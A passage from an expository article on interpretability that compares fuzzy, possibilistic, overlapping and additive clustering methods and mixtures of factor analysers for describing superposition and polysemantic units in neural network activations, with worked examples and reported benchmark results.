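It has no reason to prefer the concept directions. At a solution the prototypes lie on opposite sides of the centre, (0.5, 0.5), each about 0.46 away from it. The pair can then be turned to any angle without changing the objective, which stays at about 0.83. The starting prototypes therefore decide what the clusters mean:

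- With prototypes near (0.95, 0.5) and (0.05, 0.5), the clusters stand for "cat" and "no cat". A cat on a car and a cat alone both get 0.82 in the cat cluster, and the memberships carry no information about cars.
- With prototypes near (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82), they stand for "cat without a car" and "car without a cat". A cat on a car gets 0.5 and 0.5.
- With prototypes near (0.82, 0.82) and (0.18, 0.18), they stand for "both" and "neither". A cat on a car now gets 0.96 in the cluster for both, and a cat alone gets 0.5 and 0.5.

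In the last case, an even split means that exactly one concept is present, so an analyst who took it as a sign of overlap would be wrong.

With four clusters, one prototype can be placed on each kind of photograph, which brings the objective to zero. The photograph of the cat on the car then has a membership of 1 in its own cluster and 0 in the others. This description is accurate, but the overlap between the two concepts now appears only in the prototype's position, (1, 0) + (0, 1), and not in the memberships.

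### Combinations and directions

Giving every combination of concepts its own cluster soon becomes impractical, because k independent concepts have 2^k combinations but only k directions. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) makes this argument more generally, counting clustering, mixture models and decision trees among the methods whose parameter count must grow in proportion to the number of regions they distinguish. An additive code can distinguish exponentially many regions because it reuses each direction in many combinations.

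Graded memberships do not remove this gap. The review describes continuous memberships as "only slightly better" than hard ones and the remaining difference in representational power as exponential. Memberships can identify several concepts at once if the concepts' directions are known beforehand. Suppose there are ten perpendicular concepts with a prototype on each, and three are present at strength 1. At m = 2, each of the three gets a membership of 0.15 and each absent concept gets 0.08, so the memberships identify all three, while a hard label would identify only one. The algorithm may not find these prototypes itself, because its objective favors prototypes close to the data, and the data lie at combinations of concepts when concepts combine freely.

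Superposition requires concepts to be sparse, which weakens the 2^k argument in one respect. With 100 concepts and at most two present at a time, there are 5,051 combinations, including the empty one, which is far fewer than 2^100 but still about 50 times the number of directions. If at most one concept can be present at a time, 101 clusters are enough.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes this trade-off in neural networks, using coloured shapes as an example. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has one neuron for each of the 16 pairs, such as "red circle". A compositional code has only eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape. A dense code could give every pair its own pattern over four on-off neurons, but the colours and shapes would no longer have components of their own. Olah argues that free combination and superposition compete for space, because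 a layer with a given number of neurons can store either about that many freely combining concepts or exponentially many that do not combine. Assigning each input to a single concept therefore loses least when superposition is most extreme.

Clusters of combinations also have an advantage. A layer with one neuron per color-shape pair can distinguish a red circle next to a blue square from a blue circle next to a red square, whereas a purely compositional code would activate the same four neurons for both scenes. If a network treats a combination as a unit, a cluster may describe that combination better than a sum.

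### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) makes a related case for describing networks by regions as well as directions. It considers networks whose neurons output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Each neuron divides the space of activations into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, the neurons in a series of layers divide the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same neurons are on for every input, so those layers apply a single linear transformation plus a constant.

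Each polytope has its own spline code, a list of ones and zeros that shows which neurons are on and off. Neighbouring polytopes differ in only one neuron and usually transform their inputs in similar ways. This suggests that a polysemantic direction may pass through several regions, each with a single meaning.

To test this, Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN to cluster the activation vectors of layers in InceptionV1 and the smallest GPT-2. They report that most clusters had one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Clustering the spline codes of GPT-2 also gave coherent groups, although these codes record only which neurons are on. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained expressions for groups of patients in medical trials.

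These results support using clusters to find regions with a consistent meaning, but not the stronger claim that directions have no stable meaning. Black and colleagues also looked for 64 directions in the fourth layer of GPT-2 with non-negative matrix factorization, an additive method. The directions it found were largely monosemantic, even though the individual neurons were not.

A second experiment measured how many polytope boundaries lie between two images, relative to the distance between their activation vectors. In a trained InceptionV1, the boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was statistically significant, grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. The boundaries are therefore weakly related to meaning.

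The third experiment is relevant to scaling vectors to length one. Multiplying a hidden activation vector by a large enough number changes the class that InceptionV1 predicts, so a direction does not have the same effect at every strength. Black and colleagues expected these changes where boundaries were dense, but they often occurred in regions with few boundaries. They consider their hypothesis only partly supported.

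A region with one recognisable meaning can still combine several concepts. For example, finding a coherent cluster of photographs of cats on cars does not separate the cats from the cars. Black and colleagues concede that the polytope view does not yet let us understand representations in terms of features that can be understood independently. Clustering amounts to an additive code in which only one direction can be active at a time, and graded memberships change this only if their values correspond to real amounts of each concept.

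### Concepts that exclude each other

Such a correspondence is possible when concepts are mutually exclusive and inputs can lie between them. Suppose every input is a blend of two concepts, with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. In the perpendicular example, all the activation vectors lie on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither (1, 1) nor (0, 0) can occur, so evenly split memberships can only mean that the input is half one concept and half the other.

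Fuzzy c-means can still give the wrong proportions. For a blend of 70% and 30%, the vector is (0.7, 0.3), but the memberships at m = 2 are 0.84 and 0.16. At m = 3 they are exactly 0.7 and 0.3, because they then depend on distances rather than squared distances. Setting m = 3 works for two prototypes but not for three. Halfway between two corners of an equilateral triangle, the correct proportions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while m = 3 gives 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. Writing each vector as a weighted average of the corners gives the proportions directly.

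Some networks appear to represent quantities of this kind. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences from a process with hidden states. At each point, the sequence so far makes some states more likely than others. The networks represent these probabilities as positions inside a simplex, a triangle generalized to any number of corners, with one corner for each state. A position halfway between two corners means the two states are equally likely, not that both are present.

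The evidence that a triangle in a model's activations represents beliefs is strongest in artificial data. Natural text has no labels for the underlying states, so this is hard to confirm in a language model.

Exclusive states can also be only part of what a network represents. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by five independent processes, three of which had three hidden states each. The networks received only a single stream of symbols, with nothing to indicate that five processes had produced it.

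A joint representation, which covers every combination of the five processes' states, would need 242 dimensions, while separate representations need only 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10, compared with the 135 expected from a joint representation. Shai and colleagues found similar results in larger models, which had room for all 242 dimensions. The representations of the processes occupied perpendicular parts of the activation space.

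For a layer like this, one set of memberships over the whole activation vector would describe the data poorly, but a separate set for each three-state process would suit it. *Representation Learning* calls the general approach multi-clustering, in which several clusterings run in parallel or on different parts of the input. The memberships within one process sum to one, but a high membership in one process's state does not lower the memberships in another's. The right parts of the space must be found first, which is difficult. The parts were perpendicular in these experiments, so the results do not show that the approach would work under superposition.

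Some evidence suggests that mutually exclusive concepts share dimensions. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, concepts that never occurred together tended to take opposing directions, while concepts that often occurred together tended to be perpendicular if there was room. Clustering could therefore work reasonably well within a small group of overlapping directions but still fail for the whole layer. However, this evidence comes from artificial data, and real concepts are seldom perfectly exclusive.

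### Shares that superposition defines

Superposition has a graded share of its own, which does not depend on clusters or on m. Elhage and colleagues called it feature dimensionality, and it measures how much of a dimension each concept has to itself. For concept i, with direction dᵢ, it is

Dᵢ = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the concept. The denominator adds up the squared overlaps of all the concept directions with this one, including its own.

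In the perpendicular example, the direction for cats overlaps only with itself, so its dimensionality is 1. In the triangle, the overlaps are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the dimensionality is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. Two concepts in opposite directions get 1/2 each, and five in a pentagon get 2/5 each. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions and found that the dimensionalities clustered at such fractions.

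These shares also have a fixed total, but the layer's number of dimensions limits it, whereas the total of memberships is fixed by a rule of the algorithm. Three concepts with shares of 2/3 each fill the two dimensions of the plane, and two with shares of 1/2 each fill one dimension. Shi and colleagues point out that the quantity is identical to one called feature capacity, whose total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

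The two measures can therefore disagree completely, so memberships of 0.5 or 1 don't indicate whether concepts are in superposition. In the perpendicular example, a photograph of a cat on a car has memberships of 0.5 and 0.5, although each concept has its own dimension. In the triangle, a photograph of a cat alone has a membership of 1, although the cat direction overlaps with two others.

Feature dimensionality describes a concept rather than a neuron. A rotation can make every neuron respond to two concepts while both concepts keep a dimensionality of 1. A neuron is described by its coordinate in each concept direction. In the triangle, the neuron along the horizontal axis has coordinates of 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and dogs. These coordinates cannot all be memberships, because memberships are never negative. Computing feature dimensionality also requires the concept directions,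 which nobody knows in advance for a trained network.

A later measure estimates the amount of superposition in a whole layer from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives a share pᵢ for each latent, and the shares sum to one. The effective number of features is

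F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Four equally used latents give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. If an autoencoder recovered the three concepts of the triangle and they were equally common, the degree of superposition would be 3/2 = 1.5 effective features per neuron.

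Dividing by a total causes no difficulty here because the shares describe how much the layer uses each latent across a whole dataset. The coefficients for a single photograph can still all be large or all be small. However, F contains no information about any particular input or unit.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 concepts into five neurons. The autoencoder estimates correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. They also applied dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, to other small networks. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic because it encourages a network to spread each concept over several neurons. But the effective number of features fell by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies leave room for fewer concepts, so polysemanticity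 can rise while superposition falls.

The absolute value of F is less reliable than comparisons between networks. With a weak penalty on the autoencoder's activations, F kept growing with the number of latents, because the autoencoder split single features into several, but with a stronger penalty F levelled off. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing layers or networks only when the autoencoders have the same settings.

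## Variants of fuzzy clustering that allow full membership in several clusters

When memberships must sum to one, a photograph of a cat on a car cannot belong fully to both the cat cluster and the car cluster. Some later methods drop this rule, and others describe an item as a combination of several clusters. Only some of these methods can distinguish a photograph that contains both a cat and a car from one that contains neither.

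### Typicality and sharing

Keller and Krishnapuram (1993), in *Possibilistic clustering for shape recognition*, objected that fuzzy c-means memberships do not match the intuitive idea of a degree of belonging. Each membership compares an item's distance to one prototype with its distances to all of them. Ferraro and Giordani, in *On possibilistic clustering with repulsion constraints for imprecise data*, therefore interpret membership as a degree of sharing. An outlier far from every prototype can still get a membership near 1 if one prototype is much nearer than the rest. For example, at m = 2, an item with squared distances of 100 and 10,000 to two prototypes has a membership of 0.99 in the nearer cluster.

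In *A possibilistic approach to clustering* (1993), Krishnapuram and Keller proposed judging each cluster separately, so that a membership measures how compatible an item is with the cluster's prototype, often called its typicality. *Soft Transition from Probabilistic to Possibilistic Fuzzy Clustering* (Masulli and Rovetta, 2005) explains that fuzzy c-means memberships resemble the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, while possibilistic memberships resemble those of independent events. The possibilistic description better fits concepts that can occur together, such as French and dogs.

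Possibilistic c-means minimizes

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼᵐ dᵢⱼ² + Σⱼ ηⱼ Σᵢ (1 − uᵢⱼ)ᵐ

The first term is the fuzzy c-means objective. The second replaces the sum rule by adding a cost for low memberships. Setting the derivative with respect to one membership to zero gives uᵐ⁻¹d² = η(1 − u)ᵐ⁻¹, and therefore

u = 1 / (1 + (d²/η)^(1/(m−1)))

This formula uses only the distance to the cluster's own prototype. The parameter η is the squared distance at which the membership is 0.5, whatever the value of m. With η = 1 and m = 2, an item at squared distances of 1 and 4 from two prototypes has memberships of 0.5 and 0.2, while an item at squared distances of 100 and 400 has memberships of about 0.01 and 0.002. Fuzzy c-means gives both items the same memberships.

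Analysts usually run fuzzy c-means first and set each cluster's η to the average squared distance of its items from its prototype, weighted by membership. Any failure in that run affects η. For example, if all the prototypes have collapsed to the mean of the data, every cluster gets the same η.

Memberships can still flatten in high dimensions without the sum rule. In the earlier example with two well-separated groups in 768 dimensions, an item's squared distance was typically 768 to its own cluster and 868 to the other. With η = 768, its typicality is 0.50 in its own cluster and 0.47 in the other.

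### Possibilistic memberships for two concepts

The table shows the formula's values for the two perpendicular concepts, with prototypes at (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for cars, η = 1 and m = 2.

| Activation vector | Content | Possibilistic memberships (cat, car) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Cat | 1 and 0.33 |
| (1, 1) | Cat and car | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | Neither | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Both at half strength | 0.67 and 0.67 |
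| (3, 0) | Cat at three times the strength | 0.2 and 0.09 |
| (10, 10) | Both at ten times the strength | 0.005 and 0.005 |

The photograph with both concepts and the photograph with neither still get identical memberships. When both concepts are strongly present, at (10, 10), the memberships are close to zero. Anyone reading them as amounts would conclude that this photograph contains less of each concept than the photograph with neither.

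Changing η doesn't help. With η = 10, the photograph of the cat on the car has a membership of 0.91 in both clusters, but so does the empty photograph, and a cat alone has 0.83 in the car cluster. With η = 0.1, the memberships of the first two photographs drop to 0.09 in both clusters. An item has a membership of exactly 1 only if it lies on the cluster's prototype, so no item can have full membership in two clusters with different prototypes, even though the membership rule permits it.

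The problem therefore comes from measuring distance to a prototype as well as from requiring memberships to sum to one. Projecting onto the two concept directions distinguishes the two points, giving 10 and 10 for (10, 10) and 0 and 0 for (0, 0).

Masulli and Rovetta also propose an intermediate scheme for events that are neither fully exclusive nor fully independent. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how far the memberships may depart from the sum rule. At α = 1 they must sum to one, and as α approaches 0 the constraint disappears. At α = 0.5, two equal memberships can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.71. This allows some overlap, but the memberships still depend only on distances, so the two photographs remain indistinguishable.

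### Coincident clusters

Barni, Cappellini and Mecocci (1996) reported in *Comments on "A possibilistic approach to clustering"* that the algorithm tends to place several prototypes in the same position. Ferraro and Giordani attribute this to the objective, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each cluster. The objective has no penalty for placing two prototypes on the same group.

At m = 2, with the best memberships, an item at distance d from a cluster's prototype adds ηd²/(η + d²) to the objective for that cluster. This amount never exceeds η, however far away the item is. Suppose 60 photographs of cats lie at 0 on a line and 40 of cars lie at 10, with η = 1. A prototype on the cats adds about 39.6, all of it from the cars, and one on the cars adds about 59.4. Placing one prototype on each group therefore gives a total of 99.0, while placing both on the cats gives only 79.2, so the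 solution that minimizes this objective has no prototype for the cars.

The more useful arrangement, with one prototype on each group, is a local minimum here. In *A Novel Approach to Noise Clustering for Outlier Detection*, Rehm, Klawonn and Kruse consider it an inconsistency of the method that the desired result can be a local minimum rather than the global one.

Coincident clusters are particularly misleading when testing whether concepts overlap. For the four equally common photographs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with η = 1 and m = 2, two prototypes that start on the concept directions both move to the centre, (0.5, 0.5). All four photographs then have a high membership, 0.67, in both clusters, but only because the clusters are duplicates.

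In reply to Barni and colleagues, Krishnapuram and Keller (1996) re-examined the principles of the method. They suggested, among other remedies, starting from a fuzzy c-means solution, which makes the algorithm more likely to end in a useful local minimum. Ferraro and Giordani instead build on a method by Timm and colleagues, which adds a repulsion term to the objective. The term contains the inverse squared distance between each pair of prototypes, so it grows without limit as two prototypes converge. The analyst has to choose the term's strength, and the membership formula does not change.

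Pal and colleagues took another approach in 2005 by calculating both kinds of value. Their possibilistic fuzzy c-means, whose objective appears in R Documentation's *pfcm*, a manual page for statistical software, minimizes

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ (a uᵢⱼᵐ + b tᵢⱼʷ) dᵢⱼ² + Σⱼ ηⱼ Σᵢ (1 − tᵢⱼ)ʷ

The memberships u must sum to one for each item, but the typicalities t do not have to. The exponent w has the same role for typicalities as m has for memberships, and the analyst chooses a and b to set how much weight memberships and typicalities get. An earlier hybrid required each cluster's typicalities to sum to one over all the items, which made them tiny in large datasets. With 10,000 items, the average would be 0.0001.

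Having both memberships and typicalities can resolve some ambiguities. In the earlier example of five items on a line, the item at 5 had equal memberships in clusters centred near 1 and 9. With b = 1, w = 2 and η = 1, its typicality is only about 0.06 in each cluster, so it is a poor example of either group. However, the cat on the car and the empty photograph have the same memberships and the same typicalities, so these values cannot distinguish them.

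### A cluster for noise

Davé's noise clustering, introduced in 1991, still requires each item's memberships to sum to one, but adds a noise cluster that has no position. Every item is treated as being the same distance δ from this cluster. An item much farther than δ from all the ordinary prototypes therefore has most of its membership in the noise cluster and little influence on where those prototypes settle.

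Noise clustering with a single ordinary cluster and δ² = η gives the possibilistic membership formula. Possibilistic c-means is therefore equivalent to fitting each cluster separately, with its own noise cluster.

In the two-concept example with δ = 1 and m = 2, the photograph at (10, 10) has a membership of 0.99 in the noise cluster, which seems useful because it is unlike either prototype. But a cat alone at strength 3 has a membership of 0.74 in the noise cluster, although it contains nothing unusual. The cat on the car and the empty photograph each have a membership of one third in all three clusters.

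A noise cluster can thus flag items that are far from every prototype, but it cannot show why. The cause may be an error, an unusually strong concept, a concept without a prototype or a rare combination of concepts. Discarding the flagged inputs of a polysemantic unit could remove the mixtures that an analyst wants to find.

The results also depend on δ. If it is too small, ordinary items count as noise, and if it is too large, outliers pull on the prototypes as before. Davé's original rule makes δ² proportional to the average squared distance between items and prototypes. Rehm and colleagues point out that this average stays high when there are more prototypes, even though each item is then closer to its own prototype. They instead estimate the volume that the data occupy, divide it equally among the clusters and set δ to 1.5 times the radius of a ball with the volume of one cluster's share.

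They tested both rules on two groups of 20 points and five stray points. With two ordinary prototypes, the new rule identified two more outliers than the old one. With four, the old rule found none, while the new one gave the same result as with two. The test is too small to show how the rule would behave with activation vectors. In the 768-dimensional example, with prototypes at the true centres, δ² = 868 and m = 2, a typical item has a noise membership of 0.32. Moving the item 10 units away from its group in a new direction raises its noise membership only to 0.35.

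### Averaging prototypes

Other methods compare an item with a combination of prototypes. *An extended version of the k-means method for overlapping clustering* (Cleuziou, 2008) describes overlapping k-means, which lets an item belong to several clusters and compares it with the average of their prototypes. The method minimizes the total squared distance between items and these averages. If each item could belong to only one cluster, it would be ordinary k-means.

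For each item, the algorithm starts with the nearest prototype and adds the next nearest as long as the average of the chosen prototypes moves closer to the item. An item in two clusters has a quarter as much weight in each prototype as an item in one cluster. An item split evenly between two clusters has the same weight in fuzzy c-means at m = 2.

The photograph of the cat on the car, at (1, 1), has a squared distance of 1 from each prototype and 0.5 from their average, (0.5, 0.5), so overlapping k-means assigns it to both clusters. But it also assigns the empty photograph, at (0, 0), to both, because that photograph has the same squared distances and every item must belong to at least one cluster.

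The fitted prototypes are as arbitrary as they were for fuzzy c-means. With two clusters, the model allows only three positions for an item: the two prototypes and the point halfway between them. For the four equally common photographs, prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the smallest possible total squared error, which is 1, but so do prototypes at (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the second case, the photographs in both clusters are those with exactly one concept.

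Overlapping k-means can still be useful when mixtures lie between groups. Ben N'Cir and Essoussi (2013), in *On the Extension of k-Means for Overlapping Clustering*, give the example of a film that is partly action and partly horror, and so does not fully belong to either genre. Cleuziou tested overlapping k-means on three sets of news articles with known topics, using the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true labels found). It scored 0.55, 0.76 and 0.34, compared with 0.45, 0.49 and 0.34 for fuzzy memberships cut off at the best threshold.

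### Proportions of a prototype

Nascimento, Mirkin and Moura-Pires (2003), in *Modeling proportional membership in fuzzy clustering*, give memberships a more literal meaning. A membership of 0.6 means that the item reflects 60% of the cluster's prototype. Mendes (2018), in *Mining Extremes through Fuzzy Clustering*, gives the basic objective as

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − uᵢⱼvⱼ|²

where yᵢ is the item's vector after centring and rescaling the data. The method neither sums nor averages the prototypes. It scales each one by its membership and compares the result with the whole item separately. The memberships must still sum to one.

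If we leave out the centring and rescaling and the prototypes are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best unconstrained memberships for an item at (a, b) are a and b, its projections onto the two directions. These values would distinguish the cat on the car from the empty photograph, but the sum rule forces both items to memberships of 0.5 and 0.5. Possibilistic clustering has the opposite fault because it drops the sum rule but keeps the distance to a fixed prototype.

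Proportional memberships suit blends of mutually exclusive concepts. For the vector (0.7, 0.3), they are 0.7 and 0.3, unlike the fuzzy c-means memberships at m = 2.

Two other versions weight each squared error by the membership or by its square, so clusters in which an item has low membership count less. Mendes summarizes Nascimento's tests on artificial data with 5 to 180 dimensions and three to six original prototypes. In the highest dimensions, some fuzzy c-means prototypes merged, and the basic proportional method pushed some of its prototypes out of the data. The two weighted versions found the correct number of prototypes. The data came from the proportional model, which favoured the proportional methods.

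Nascimento and Mirkin (2017), in *Ideal type model and an associated method for relational fuzzy clustering*, describe a 1990 model by Mirkin and Satarov that represents each item as a true weighted average of "ideal types", with weights that sum to one. They warn that the model requires the ideal types to be far from the observations.

That distance can be an advantage for the four photographs. Suppose the ideal types are (2, 0) for cats, (0, 2) for cars and (0, 0) for neither. The cat on the car then has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a cat alone has 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the empty photograph has 0, 0 and 1. The cat weight is 0.5 with or without the car, even though the weights must sum to 1, because the third type takes the remaining weight. But other triangles containing all four photographs would fit them equally well, so the fit alone does not determine what the weights mean. If ten perpendicular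 concepts could all be present at strength 1, their types would have to lie at strength 10.

### Summing prototypes

Shepard and Arabie's additive clustering, from 1979, describes the similarity between two items by the clusters they share:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ aᵢₖ aⱼₖ

Here aᵢₖ is 1 if item i belongs to cluster k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the cluster's weight. A cat on a car is similar to a cat because they share one cluster, and to a car because they share another. Tenenbaum, in *Learning the structure of similarity*, connects this idea to models in which several hidden causes combine to produce each observation.

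Mirkin later developed a version that works directly on vectors. Rossbroich, Durieux and Wilderjans (2022), in *Model selection strategies for determining the optimal number of overlapping clusters*, write it as X = AP + E, which for a single item is

xᵢ = Σₖ aᵢₖ pₖ + eᵢ

Each item is the sum of its clusters' prototypes, pₖ, plus an error. It can belong to one cluster, several or none. Rossbroich and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary mixture model, which assumes that a single component produced each item. In that model, a responsibility of 0.5 therefore means that it is uncertain which component produced the item.

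Apart from the error term, this is the additive code from the superposition hypothesis, with each prototype as a concept direction and every coefficient restricted to 0 or 1. The cat on the car is (1, 0) + (0, 1), and the empty photograph belongs to no cluster. Two clusters fit the four photographs with zero error only when the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Unlike the averaging methods, summing recovers the concepts from these data.

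It also works for three concepts at 120 degrees in a plane, except that it cannot separate "all three" from "none", because both have the same activation vector. An input with both a cat and a car no longer has any membership in the dog cluster.

The position of zero matters, however. Ben N'Cir and Essoussi point out that the body temperature of a patient with two diseases is not the sum of the temperatures each disease causes, and that such data may need centring first. But centring the four photographs moves the empty one from (0, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5), and two clusters can then no longer reproduce the data exactly. An extra cluster that contains every item can correct this by adding the same offset to all of them.

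Finding the memberships also takes a lot of computation, because the alternating least squares algorithm tries every combination of clusters for each item, more than a million with 20 clusters. The user must again choose the number of clusters. Rossbroich and colleagues assume that this number is smaller than the number of variables, but superposition requires more concept directions than dimensions.

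Ben N'Cir and Essoussi compared the summing and averaging methods on data with known labels. The table gives the F-measures. Fuzzy c-means assigned an item to every cluster in which its membership was at least 0.3.

| Data | True labels per item | K-means | Fuzzy c-means | Averaging | Summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 films | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 593 pieces of music | 1.86 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
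| 2,407 images of scenes | 1.07 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 | Over 24 hours |

Fuzzy c-means scored zero on the scenes because no image had a membership of 0.3 or more in any of the six clusters. The images had 192 dimensions, which probably pushed the memberships towards one sixth.

Summing did best on the music, where overlap was greatest, but this is weak evidence that it found the right overlaps, because it assigned an average of 3.46 emotions to each piece, nearly twice the true number. Assigning all six emotions to every piece would give an F-measure of about 0.47, higher than any of the methods achieved.

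Restricting coefficients to 0 and 1 also loses the strength of each concept. A cat at strength 3 and a cat at strength 1 both get a coefficient of 1 for the cat cluster, and the difference between them becomes part of the error. Allowing any non-negative coefficient preserves the strengths and gives the full additive code, which sparse autoencoders and some forms of matrix factorization fit to real activations.

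## Graded descriptions tested on real models

Researchers have fitted several graded descriptions to language models, including mixture models of whole layers, probability distributions for single neurons, and additive codes. None of them uses the fuzzy c-means formula. Most comparisons also change several things at once, so they seldom isolate the effect of grading. The closest test of grading alone was on single neurons, where grading reduced the side effects of an intervention but only slightly improved its selectivity.

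### Regions with local directions

The closest relative of fuzzy c-means is the mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from 1996 that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models. It divides activation space into regions, each with a prototype and a few local directions along which its members vary. The model treats each activation vector as coming from one region, k:

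x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's prototype, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, z says how far the vector lies along each of them, and ε is noise. The spread of region k is described by the covariance matrix Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the noise variance of each coordinate. The responsibility of region k for x is then

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σₗ πₗ N(x; μₗ, Cₗ)

where πₖ is the region's overall share of the data and N is the density of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

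Responsibilities sum to one, as fuzzy c-means memberships do. If all regions are equally common and have the same spread σ in every direction, Rₖ is proportional to exp(−dₖ²/2σ²), so responsibilities depend on the differences between squared distances, whereas memberships depend on their ratios. Fitting the mixture estimates the spread from the data, but in fuzzy c-means the analyst chooses m.

The local directions change the result further. Suppose two regions have prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 3), and both have variances of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. An item at (4, 0) is at squared distances of 16 and 9, so fuzzy c-means with m = 2 gives it memberships of 0.36 and 0.64. The mixture divides each squared displacement by the variance in that direction, which gives 1.6 and 9. The first region's responsibility is then 0.98, because the item differs from its prototype only in the direction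 in which that region's members vary most.

Local directions also help with the photographs of cats and cars. Suppose the cat region is centred at (1, 0) with a local direction pointing towards cars, and the car region is centred at (0, 1) with one pointing towards cats. The cat on the car, at (1, 1), and the empty photograph, at (0, 0), still both get responsibilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but their local coordinates differ. The cat on the car is one step along the local direction of either region, while the empty photograph is at zero on both. Assigning the cat on the car to one region would lose little, because the cat prototype plus a step towards cars gives (1, 1).

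Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on 100 million activation vectors from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They initialized the prototypes from a k-means solution. Completely random starts often led to poor solutions in which the prototypes were closer together, at an average distance of 72 compared with 108.

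Some of the resulting regions cover a single word, such as "National", with local directions that separate sports leagues from government committees. Others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. A concept can also extend over several regions. In a language model's comparison of examples, 61% of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A vector whose responsibility is split between two neighbouring regions may therefore belong to a single broad concept.

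### What the mixture's results depend on

In one of three comparisons between the mixture and existing sparse autoencoders, Shafran and colleagues broke activation vectors into parts and judged how much of each vector's description people could interpret in context. The share was 96% for the mixture and 29% for the autoencoders, but the two were judged somewhat differently. The mixture has only two parts for each vector, a prototype and a local offset, and students judged the offset by looking at neighbouring examples. For the autoencoders, a language model compared an existing description of each active latent with the text.

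The second comparison was on steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to push its output towards a concept. The score combines how well the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. The mixture steers by moving an activation vector part of the way towards a prototype. Its median score was roughly double that of the autoencoder latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, with one Llama layer as an exception. The mixture scored higher because its text expressed the concept better, though its fluency was slightly lower on average. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

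The third comparison tested whether each method could find the part of an activation vector that controls a particular answer. On questions about the continent, language or country of an entity, the mixture scored between 60% and 86%, and the autoencoders between 56% and 72%. On multiple-choice questions, where the target was the position of the correct answer, the mixture scored 80% on Gemma and 71% on Llama, and the autoencoders scored 65% and 66%. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own data, which may have given the mixtures an advantage over general-purpose autoencoders.

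On Gemma, using only the prototypes, without the local directions, left the scores for continents, languages and countries almost unchanged but reduced the multiple-choice score from 80% to 39%. A single factor analyser, which has local directions but no division into regions, also matched the mixture on continents, languages and countries but reached only 35% on multiple choice. The harder multiple-choice task therefore needed both regions and local directions.

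The method did not necessarily need graded responsibilities in this experiment, because it selected the most likely region and then used only that region and its local coordinates, which is a hard assignment. Shafran and colleagues also describe the mixture as reconstructing a vector from a single region. K-means with the same number of clusters had 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's squared error, but k-means has no local directions. A comparison that kept the local directions and varied only the sharing between regions would have isolated the effect of grading.

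Responsibilities may also be close to 0 or 1 in practice. In the earlier example of two groups in 768 dimensions, the squared distances differ by 100, so with the correct spread a typical item's responsibility in its own group is within 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. Overlapping regions in a real layer could produce more even splits. Like fuzzy c-means, the mixture cannot reject a vector that fits none of its components, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge.

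### An independent test

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested the mixture on concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. The benchmark steers a language model with random points from a method's representation of a concept. A good representation of animals should produce texts that all mention animals and together cover many kinds. The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines these two properties with fluency and how well the text follows the original instruction.

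The table shows average scores over six concepts. The single factor analyser has one prototype and one set of local directions, fitted to examples of the concept. For the mixture and the sparse autoencoder, Appapogu and colleagues instead trained a model on general text or used an existing one, then selected the parts most closely associated with the concept.

| Language model | Mixture | Sparse autoencoder | Single factor analyser | Prompting |
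|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
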